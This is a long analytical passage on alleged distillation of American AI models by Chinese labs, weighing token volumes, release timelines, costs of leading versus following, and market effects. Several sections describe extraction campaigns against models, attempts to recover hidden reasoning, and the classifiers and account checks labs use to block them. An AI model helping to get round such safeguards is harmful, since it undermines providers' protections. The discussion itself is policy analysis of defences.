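A small campaign can also matter a lot. At Lambert's rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would be 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek had used about 4 billion tokens of R1's text to give small models most of R1's ability in competition mathematics. Some of DeepSeek's requests also used Claude as a grader, and a grade can be useful even though it is very short.

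By the same conversion, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, up to a quarter of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Alibaba probably did not fine-tune its models on that much of Claude's text. The exchanges may have been much shorter than Lambert assumed, or Alibaba may have thrown most of them away.

Some of the traffic had other uses. According to Infobae, Anthropic said that Moonshot had passed about 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot also trained on such answers, but they would have saved Moonshot the work of producing its own whether or not it trained on them. Alibaba used Claude to build its internal training software and to help with research on model architecture, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's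 programming tool, to write and check its own software. Using Claude for programming is common among companies worldwide and isn't distillation, but it may have helped these labs as much as the training data did.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes the best argument that distillation matters more than these quantities suggest. A student model that has learned from good examples can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns more from that stage. The lab can then use the improved model's output when it pre-trains the next one, which starts from a higher level. CNAS calls this a flywheel, because each round adds to the gains from the last. A follower that begins with a leader's examples skips the slow early rounds.

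This is plausible, and DeepSeek expected its own distilled students to improve in the same way with further reinforcement learning. However, the follower must provide its own chips, tasks and software for every later round. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, also says the student's ability depends partly on the follower's compute. The early advantage may also shrink. Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data and compute, ordinary training did as well as distillation, though they studied pre-training, not long tasks with software tools.

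The history of the gap between US and Chinese models doesn't show how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, SCSP estimates that the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind in September 2023 and about three points behind in January 2025, when R1 came out. The gap then grew to about nine points by November 2025, although by the agencies' account several more Chinese labs had started distilling American models by then. One might have expected the gap to keep shrinking if distillation were the main source of Chinese progress, but American labs were also improving quickly, and the gap might have grown even more without distillation. SCSP cautions that convergence doesn't establish what caused it.

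A lab could measure the benefit by post-training two copies of the same base model, one with Claude's answers and one without. Only the followers can run that comparison on their own models, and they have good reason to keep the result private. Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, supports action against distillation but concedes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that it is unclear how much ability distillation transfers. The nearest thing to a measurement is still Epoch AI's tentative estimate of a several-fold reduction in compute, which comes from models whose developers mostly had better access to the teacher than an API customer does.

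### Which models could have taught DeepSeek

The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them came out after DeepSeek had released both V3, in December 2024, and R1, on 20 January 2025. The earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, appeared that February, and Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 followed over the next few months. Three of the models came out after the period the agencies give: OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

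DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for later versions, including a revised R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 that December, so the agencies may have meant the whole series. If so, most of the list makes sense, and the agencies were careless only about the dates. But the list would then be mainly evidence about the updates, and it wouldn't show how DeepSeek made the original R1, which convinced many people that China had nearly caught up.

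GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough to have helped with the original models. Training on their outputs could have improved V3's writing and its ability to follow instructions, which would help with several skills on the agencies' list, such as legal work, answering questions and creative writing. But GPT-4o was far worse than R1 at competition mathematics, so this training could not have produced reasoning at R1's level. DeepSeek says most of the improvement in competition mathematics came from reinforcement learning alone. The obvious model to distill for that kind of reasoning was o1, but it isn't on the list, and OpenAI was already hiding o1's full reasoning from customers.

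The public list doesn't support the claim that distillation was the core of R1, but none of this rules out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI's complaint to Congress is separate evidence, and the agencies may know things they have not published.

The list for Moonshot has fewer problems with dates. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, which came out more than a year before Kimi K2. The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI publishes for free, so anyone can train on its output without opening an account.

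### Five weeks between Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The most serious accusation concerns Kimi K3, because it came so close to the best American models. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026. The following week, White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed*. The agencies repeated the charge in September and said Moonshot had extracted a "significant" amount of Fable 5 data.

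Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported. That left Moonshot at most 37 days to collect Fable's answers, filter them, train on them and test the result.

Moonshot must have finished most of K3's pre-training before then. DeepSeek needed almost two months to pre-train V3, which uses about a third as many parameters per token as K3. The architecture was even older, because Moonshot had tested the main ideas in a smaller model published in 2025. So K3's design and nearly all of its general knowledge must have come from sources other than Fable.

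For post-training, by contrast, a well-prepared lab could easily collect a new model's text and train on it within five weeks. Suppose Moonshot wanted 20 billion tokens of Fable's text, as much as Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. At Lambert's rate, that would take between 800,000 and 2 million exchanges, and Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude models between May and July to Moonshot. The text would cost about $1 million at Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens. Training K3 on it once would take around 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. MiniMax had also shown that switching to a new teacher could take less than a day.

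Moonshot could have used Fable to improve K3 at coding and long tasks shortly before release, but it is less certain that it did. Anthropic expected attempts to distil Fable and launched it with classifiers, separate models that flag suspected attempts. According to Techlusive's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5* (2026), the service passes flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

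Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also gives the story limited support. It mentions only one case of illicit distillation involving Fable or the related Mythos models, which seems to have been an attempt by Z.ai to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. Infobae reports that Z.ai gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to get past. Most of the customer questions that Moonshot forwarded also went to Opus. Anthropic describes its cases as a selection, so it may know of others, and the government may have its own intelligence. But on the public evidence, K3 probably owes more to Opus than to Fable.

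VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denies any of K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the architecture. A late round of fine-tuning on Claude's answers would not produce the gain in scaling efficiency that the K3 technical report claims, but it could account for part of K3's skill as an agent. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158 on Epoch AI's index, close enough for a few points from distillation to matter.

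Moonshot presumably has saved versions of K3 from before 9 June. If it published their scores, outsiders could see how much K3 improved while Fable was available. A small improvement would refute the accusation, but a large one could also have come from the reinforcement learning that Moonshot was probably doing in those weeks.

### The defence

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. When US Commerce Department officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to NDTV. Beijing has since been more combative in public. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejected the allegations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext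 to hold back Chinese development. In private, some Chinese developers seem less confident and have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others also defended distillation in their July letter on open models, calling it a widely used way to improve and check models. Toner (2026), a Georgetown University researcher who testified to the Senate in April, said that academics commonly distil the big companies' models, and that most people in the field consider this legitimate if the result doesn't compete commercially with the teacher. American law is not much clearer about which uses are acceptable. Distillation itself is not illegal, and companies whose models are distilled complain mainly that rivals broke their terms of service and used false accounts to do it.

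Critics also accuse the leading American labs of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Tom's Hardware points out that this included pirated books. Thinking Machines used output from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to start Inkling's post-training. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's habits may have reached Inkling through K2.5.

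The charge of hypocrisy has some force as an argument about fairness, but it doesn't bear on how much Chinese labs gained from distillation. Inkling is more relevant, because it ended up well ahead of K2.5 on command-line work after further reinforcement learning. Evidently, a competent lab can start from another model's answers and get most of the later improvement from its own training. Chinese labs may well do the same, in which case distillation would be useful to them but not the core of their work.

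### Shutting distillers out

American labs have tightened their defences during 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the most valuable text for training a student model. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic measured the cut by counting reasoning tokens and banned tens of thousands of accounts.

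OpenAI reports a similar improvement in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

Both companies measured how much hidden reasoning attackers could get, but rivals can also train on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers still see. Student models in the Compress-Distill experiments still learned a good deal from condensed reasoning. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so an unnoticed campaign would make the reduction look larger than it was.

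Even if a lab blocks most of a distillation campaign, what gets through may still be useful. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If Anthropic had stopped 90 percent of that, Alibaba could still have collected 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used to train R1's students, in about three days. At 99 percent, it would have needed almost four weeks. The difference between the two ends of Anthropic's range therefore matters, especially for a follower trying to copy a model that its owner will replace within months.

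Labs can also make accounts harder to get. By the time of its February disclosure, Anthropic had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which distillers had exploited most. It was also sharing technical warning signs with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. A lab that acts alone mostly pushes distillers towards its competitors. In late November, Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A few days later, The Information reported that Chinese developers were distilling Gemini 4 and that Google was banning suspicious accounts (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation*).

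Meta can close a distiller's account, but anyone can download Muse Spark Open and run it privately, with access to all its output probabilities. The licence limits commercial use, but Meta can't enforce that limit unless it finds out about a violation.

The US agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful for training. This might work well against a rival that trains on millions of answers without checking them. But it is also the measure most likely to harm customers wrongly suspected of distillation, who would get worse answers without being told. Anthropic tells Fable users when it has switched them to another model, which seems fairer, although this also lets distillers identify which answers to discard.

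The US government has put more direct pressure on access to computing power than on distillation. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires overseas data centres to get a licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. According to VOA, some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule can limit how much a lab does with an American model's answers, though it doesn't ban training on them.

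### What it costs everyone else

The defences also affect people who aren't trying to build a rival model. Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. If that means it wrongly flags at most one legitimate request in a thousand, a programmer who sends a few thousand requests a week could still be flagged regularly.

Suppose distillers send one in every thousand requests, and the classifier catches all of theirs while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everybody else's. About half of the flagged requests would then come from innocent users. Anthropic therefore needs to look at patterns across many accounts before it bans anyone. It also charges persistent offenders for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A customer misidentified as a persistent offender could therefore be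 billed for requests that were blocked.

Anthropic said it had also given up significant revenue and turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. That is a reason to believe it takes the threat seriously, since a company that only wanted to complain about Chinese competitors could have kept taking their money.

Researchers and small companies have the most to lose from stricter checks. A university group that runs the same test on a model tens of thousands of times can look much like a distiller, and Anthropic says repetition on a narrow subject is one sign it looks for. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to study why it gave a particular answer. The big labs can make exceptions for researchers they trust, but that gives them a say in who studies their products.

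### A natural experiment

If the defences really have cut extraction by nine tenths or more, the next few Chinese releases should show how much distillation was contributing. The first reports suggest it was contributing something. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but has not done so. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a Reuters source who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too.

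Two anonymous remarks are weak evidence. GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter model behind Z.ai's recent releases, and big training runs are often late for ordinary reasons. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on that smaller model. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, the company was still making good progress after Anthropic's crackdown, though it may have collected some of the data beforehand.

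A good score for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is also weak evidence about the effect of the new defences. The model went on sale on 23 October, 11 days after Anthropic announced its results, and Moonshot probably gathered most of the training data in the summer, when extraction was easier.

The November computing rule also makes it harder to tell why a Chinese model arrives late in 2027, because its developer could be short of chips, Claude's answers, or both. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to separate the two causes. He told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, so they should slow the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on computing should do most harm to the large pre-training runs behind the flagships.

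If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, updates built on existing base models should start to disappoint in the first half of 2027. The weakness should be clearest in coding and long tasks with software tools, because the campaigns focused on those, and it should appear even at labs with plenty of chips. The agencies' case would look much stronger if these updates fell several months further behind the American leaders while pre-training kept improving as before.

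If distillation is a useful supplement, those updates should keep arriving about as far behind the frontier as usual, perhaps after a delay while the labs build more of their own training tasks. New flagship models might still be late, but mainly at the labs that lost the most computing power. Moonshot rents chips abroad for training, so it is more exposed to such a loss than Z.ai, which has begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips. A long delay to Kimi K4 would therefore be weak evidence about distillation, and a poor update to K3 would be stronger evidence.

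If Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences had no visible effect, that result would also need careful interpretation, because Chinese labs can switch to distilling Google's and Meta's models. If an update did well because its developer had switched, it would show only that Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences were not enough by themselves. Google's next counts of blocked traffic would help show whether labs are switching, as would any evidence of how much Chinese labs are using Muse Spark Open.

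## What it costs to lead and to follow

Leading labs want to shut out distillers because reusing research costs much less than doing it. Only the first lab to make a discovery has to pay for all the ideas that failed along the way. Each follower still has to build its own model, though, and the accounts of two Chinese labs suggest that followers save less on research than one might expect.

### Experiments and final runs

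Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its figures for the two Chinese companies come from their stock-market filings, and its figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's projections.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January to September 2025) | Z.ai (January to June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
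| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (including other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute for research and training was the largest expense at all three companies, making up 42 percent of Anthropic's spending, 45 percent of MiniMax's and 59 percent of Z.ai's.

Most of this compute never goes into a released model. Labs use it to test ideas at several sizes, to generate training data and to train models that they decide not to release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much remained for the final runs. They took the operations needed to train each released model and converted them into dollars:

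cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

For most of the training, they assumed that the chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They then compared the total with each company's spending on research and training compute, allowing one quarter between spending and release.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and 9.6 percent of that went to final training runs. For every dollar it spent on final runs, it spent $9.40 on other research and training compute. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent $7.10 and $3.40 respectively. A follower that could copy a leader's recipe perfectly would spend almost nothing beyond its final runs, and both companies spent far more than that.

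MiniMax's lower figure fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, and MiniMax was also behind the largest distillation campaign in Anthropic's February disclosure. But the figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure would be about $7.20 per dollar of final training, almost the same as Z.ai's. This adjusted figure is too high, because it leaves out the video models' final runs but still counts the research behind them. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

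These are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending. Some of the followers' experiments must also have tested ideas that no leader had tried, since Chinese labs have invented a good deal themselves.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure in AI, DeepSeek's $5.576 million for V3, covers only the final training run. DeepSeek reports that the run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training cost $5.33 million, adapting the model to long texts cost $0.24 million, and post-training supposedly cost $10,000.

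Many people took this as the price of catching up with OpenAI. Lynskey recounts in *LLM History Series* that Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent on 27 January 2025 because investors wondered whether labs would need fewer chips than expected.

The $5.6 million figure is believable. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu's formula gives a cost of roughly $5.4 million for that, using the middle of their ranges and the chip's higher speed for the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used. But it was a mistake to compare the $5.6 million with an American lab's whole budget. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, far more than that but only a tenth of what it spent on research and training compute.

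The $5.6 million figure for V3 left out earlier research, salaries and the cost of developing the reasoning model that wrote some of V3's post-training examples. If DeepSeek divided its compute spending as OpenAI, Z.ai or MiniMax did, a $5.6 million final run would imply total compute spending of between $25 million and $58 million. That is a rough guess about a secretive company, but the true total is very unlikely to be close to $5.6 million.

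### What imitation cost in older industries

Economists worried about cheap imitation long before language models existed. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow pointed out that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what an idea is worth until they learn it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Patents address this by letting an inventor reveal an idea and still charge for it, but they don't help a lab that wants to keep its training methods secret.

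OpenAI would have had this problem if it had tried to sell the method behind o1. Showing Google that the method worked would have meant revealing most of it. So labs sell their models' answers and keep the methods secret.

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner compared what innovators and imitators spent to bring 48 new products to market in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as innovation and took about 70 percent as long. Patents made imitation more expensive but often failed to prevent it. Competitors imitated about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

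In about one case in seven, imitating a product cost at least as much as inventing it. In these cases, the innovator usually had know-how from years of related work, which a competitor couldn't get from a patent or by examining the product. Engineers at frontier labs have this kind of know-how too.

The averages don't apply directly to AI. Mansfield and colleagues counted the cost of factories and of starting production, which an imitator had to pay in full. Figures for AI models usually cover only compute, which gets cheaper over time. Meta's cheap replication of GPT-3, for instance, came almost two years after the original. A follower that wants to catch up in four months has to pay nearly the same rates for compute as the leader.

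### The price of a teacher's answers

Text from a rival's model is one of the cheapest things a follower can buy. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens and Fable 5 costs $50, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If the cut was from the Opus 4.8 price, the new price would be $20.

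| Amount of text | Cost at $20 per million tokens | Cost at $50 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens (what DeepSeek used to train R1's students) | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| 100 billion tokens (Epoch AI's rough figure for MiniMax's campaign) | $2 million | $5 million |
| 400 billion tokens (Lambert's upper estimate for two labs' campaigns) | $8 million | $20 million |

MiniMax spent $142 million on research and training compute in nine months. Buying 100 billion tokens at $20 per million would have added $2 million, or 1.4 percent. By Denain and Wu's formula, one training pass through those tokens would cost about $160,000 for a model that uses as many parameters per token as Kimi K3.

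The real bill could be lower, because the table prices every token as output and prompt tokens cost a fifth as much. It could also be higher, because a distiller loses accounts when the model's owner bans them, and has to pay people to filter the text and run experiments with it. Those experiments could easily cost more than the text.

The leader earns very little from selling answers to a rival compared with the value of the lead it gives up. Suppose that being ahead is worth $500 million a month to the leader, and that 100 billion tokens let a rival catch up one month sooner. The leader would earn $2 million from the sale and lose 250 times as much. This helps to explain why the big labs forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and why Anthropic turns away paying traffic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*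 points out that investors can't tell how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from distillers, because the company's filings don't disclose it.

Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* proposes that leading labs sell training rights openly. Approved companies in the United States and allied countries would pay for a set amount of teacher data. The data would cover only agreed abilities and perhaps come only from models some months behind the best. The venture capital firm argues that American companies now learn from Claude and GPT only indirectly, through Chinese models that may have been trained on American ones. The proposal would partly solve Arrow's problem, because a buyer could try a small sample before paying for more. But the seller would have to charge enough to cover the sales it might lose to models trained on its data, and few startups could afford that for a recent model.

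### Why leaders release and followers give weights away

A lab could best protect a discovery by never selling the model, but it would then need another way to pay for the next one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that compute spending, $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic's sales therefore more than covered its research compute.

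Hürriyet Daily News reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic had held each of those models back for six months, some customers would have used an older Claude instead, but others would have gone to OpenAI or Google.

Delaying a release may also do little to keep an idea secret, because rivals are so close. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 by the middle of November. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October and launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work on 17 November. A lab that waits three months to hide an idea can easily find that a rival is already selling something similar.

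A lab can take a middle course by selling the strongest version of a model only to selected customers. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same base model and gave Fable extra safeguards. Epoch AI notes that selling only to selected customers would make distillation harder, though a lab that did this with all its best models would give up a large part of the market.

Selling access is worth much less to a follower. MiniMax spent nearly six dollars for each dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company with few paying customers gives up little revenue when it publishes its weights, and it may gain users who would never have tried its paid service.

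According to Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*, Chinese developers also earn money from free models through cloud platforms, contracts to build systems for companies, and charges for computing, while American labs depend mostly on subscriptions and APIs. Alibaba's cloud business is the obvious example. Moonshot has nothing comparable, which is probably why its licences set special terms for very large operators.

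The Chinese government has its own reasons to approve of open models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that they let China put AI cheaply into factories, logistics and robotics, where the country already has a strong position. A country can benefit from this even if the company that trained the model earns nothing.

### Falling prices

Followers usually compete on price. In July, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released cheaper competitors to the leading American models within eight days, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Opus 4.8. That month, OpenAI also cut the price of one of its flagship models to a fifth of what it had been.

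The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in November 2026. That level of performance was new two years ago, but the newest abilities have not become cheap in the same way. At release, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 and scored only 5.7 percent higher on a widely used index of general ability, yet Anthropic evidently expected people to buy it.

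Leading labs also undercut one another on price. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has lowered prices to win business customers from Anthropic. It priced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the level of two of its other models, and it charges 20 percent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5 percent of the cost per task. That comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at a lower one.

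Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower profits, because models are also getting cheaper to run. Anthropic says it cut its September prices "while preserving our margins". After paying to serve its customers, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A chip shortage helped, since the company had more demand than it could meet and little need to offer discounts. Margins could shrink when its new data centres open.

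### What OpenRouter's rankings measure

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one interface. In mid-July, its five most-used models were all Chinese. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists their makers as Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Fortune (2026) counted six Chinese models in the top ten.

OpenRouter's data is a poor guide to the whole market. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably do so through Anthropic's own app or API, or through a cloud company's, rather than through OpenRouter. Developers come to a marketplace partly to compare prices, so its customers are unusually likely to choose a cheap model. But the data also undercounts the use of open models, because it leaves out companies that download the weights and run them on their own machines.

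OpenRouter's ranking also counts tokens, not spending. If a cheap model and one that costs ten times as much each process half the text, the cheap one gets 9 percent of the spending. Something similar has happened at Vercel, a platform for software developers that also routes requests to many models. Open models processed more than half of its text in August, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money.

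Customers seem to be dividing their work between open models and the leading labs' models. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests, leaving the hardest 5 percent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The leaders could still make good money from that 5 percent if customers would pay the most for those tasks.

### Does copying destroy the incentive to invest?

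The worry is that followers pay little for what leaders discover, catch up before leaders recover their costs, and then take the leaders' customers. Investors who expect this would stop funding leaders, and progress would slow for everyone, including the followers.

Suppose a lab spends $3 billion to develop a model and earns an extra $500 million a month for as long as it stays ahead. A four-month lead brings in $2 billion, which is $1 billion less than the lab spent, and it needs a six-month lead to break even. On these numbers, a small change in the lag between labs could determine whether the leading lab recovers its spending.

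That calculation compares leading with doing nothing, but a lab that wants to stay in business would otherwise have to spend money on following. The $500 million is what the lab earns by being ahead instead of level, so it should be compared with the extra cost of going first.

| Cost of following | Extra cost of leading | Net gain from a four-month lead | Net gain from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
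| $1.95 billion (65 percent, the average in Mansfield and colleagues' study) | $1.05 billion | $0.95 billion | $1.95 billion |
| $0.6 billion (20 percent) | $2.4 billion | −$0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Nothing | $3 billion | −$1 billion | $0 |

If following costs 65 percent as much as leading, a lead of just over two months is enough to cover the extra cost of leading. If following costs only 20 percent as much, the lab needs a lead of almost five months. The extra income probably wouldn't stop on the day a rival caught up. If customers were slow to switch and half of it continued for another four months, the leader would earn another $1 billion, and a four-month lead would pay off even in the 20 percent case.

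The case for alarm therefore depends on following being very cheap, and the evidence for that is mixed. Teacher data and published methods are cheap, but MiniMax and Z.ai still spent several times as much on other research as on their final training runs. Epoch AI says that if spillovers were strong enough to remove followers' experiment costs, they would also discourage leaders from doing research. It concludes that spillovers have not been that strong.

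Customers also don't all leave when a cheaper model appears, as Vercel's figures show. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said that many American companies don't yet trust Chinese models enough to use them. He thought that being copied might even confirm Claude's value. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, saw merit in that view but expected the threat to Anthropic's future profits to matter more. Ritter's argument is stronger, at least over several years, because trust tends to grow with use and American companies can host Chinese weights themselves.

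So far investors have kept paying. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Investors have since become more cautious. Hopes for Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to around $1.3 trillion after its growth slowed, but it can still raise a lot of money at that valuation.

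The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how the two largest independent labs are doing.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |

Anthropic's revenue works out at $5.7 billion a month. The $500 million in the example is less than a tenth of that, so it is not an excessive guess at what a lead is worth. A development cost of $3 billion is also about right, because Anthropic spent around $1 billion a month on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year.

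Anthropic's loss doesn't look like the result of being copied. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company had booked too little computing capacity for its customers and bought $5 billion worth at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

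OpenAI's much larger loss is a better candidate, since OpenAI has been cutting prices. But it cut them mainly to catch up with Anthropic, which faces the same Chinese followers and lost very little. OpenAI also supports a huge number of free users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts its paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5 percent of the people who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI is also buying compute for unreleased models. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

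The leaders are taking a risk by promising to pay for many years of computing before they know how long their advantage will last. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow. If followers caught up in one month instead of four, it would still owe most of that money.

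Copying may do more to discourage companies that are deciding whether to become leaders. Amazon built Ergo in about six months, and Meta and SpaceX can sell models cheaply because both have other businesses to support them. A company in that position could well prefer following at 20 percent of the cost to paying for the experiments itself. Arrow expected competitive markets to invest too little in research for much the same reason, because an inventor collects only part of the benefit. An industry could have plenty of money and many good models and still leave the most expensive experiments to two or three labs.

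## Measuring how far behind a lab is

The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. Published estimates of how far followers lag behind range from about one month to ten, sometimes for the same model. Nearly all of these estimates are based on real test results, but they differ because people compare different groups of models, use different tests and mean different things by "months behind".

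### Three measurements of one model

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best closed model on sale that day, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7. The capability gap, the difference between leader and follower on a single date, was 6.1 points.

Most people want the gap in months, and the usual measure is the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. K2.6 scored 151.6. The first closed model to score at least that was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days before K2.6, so the calendar lag was about five months.

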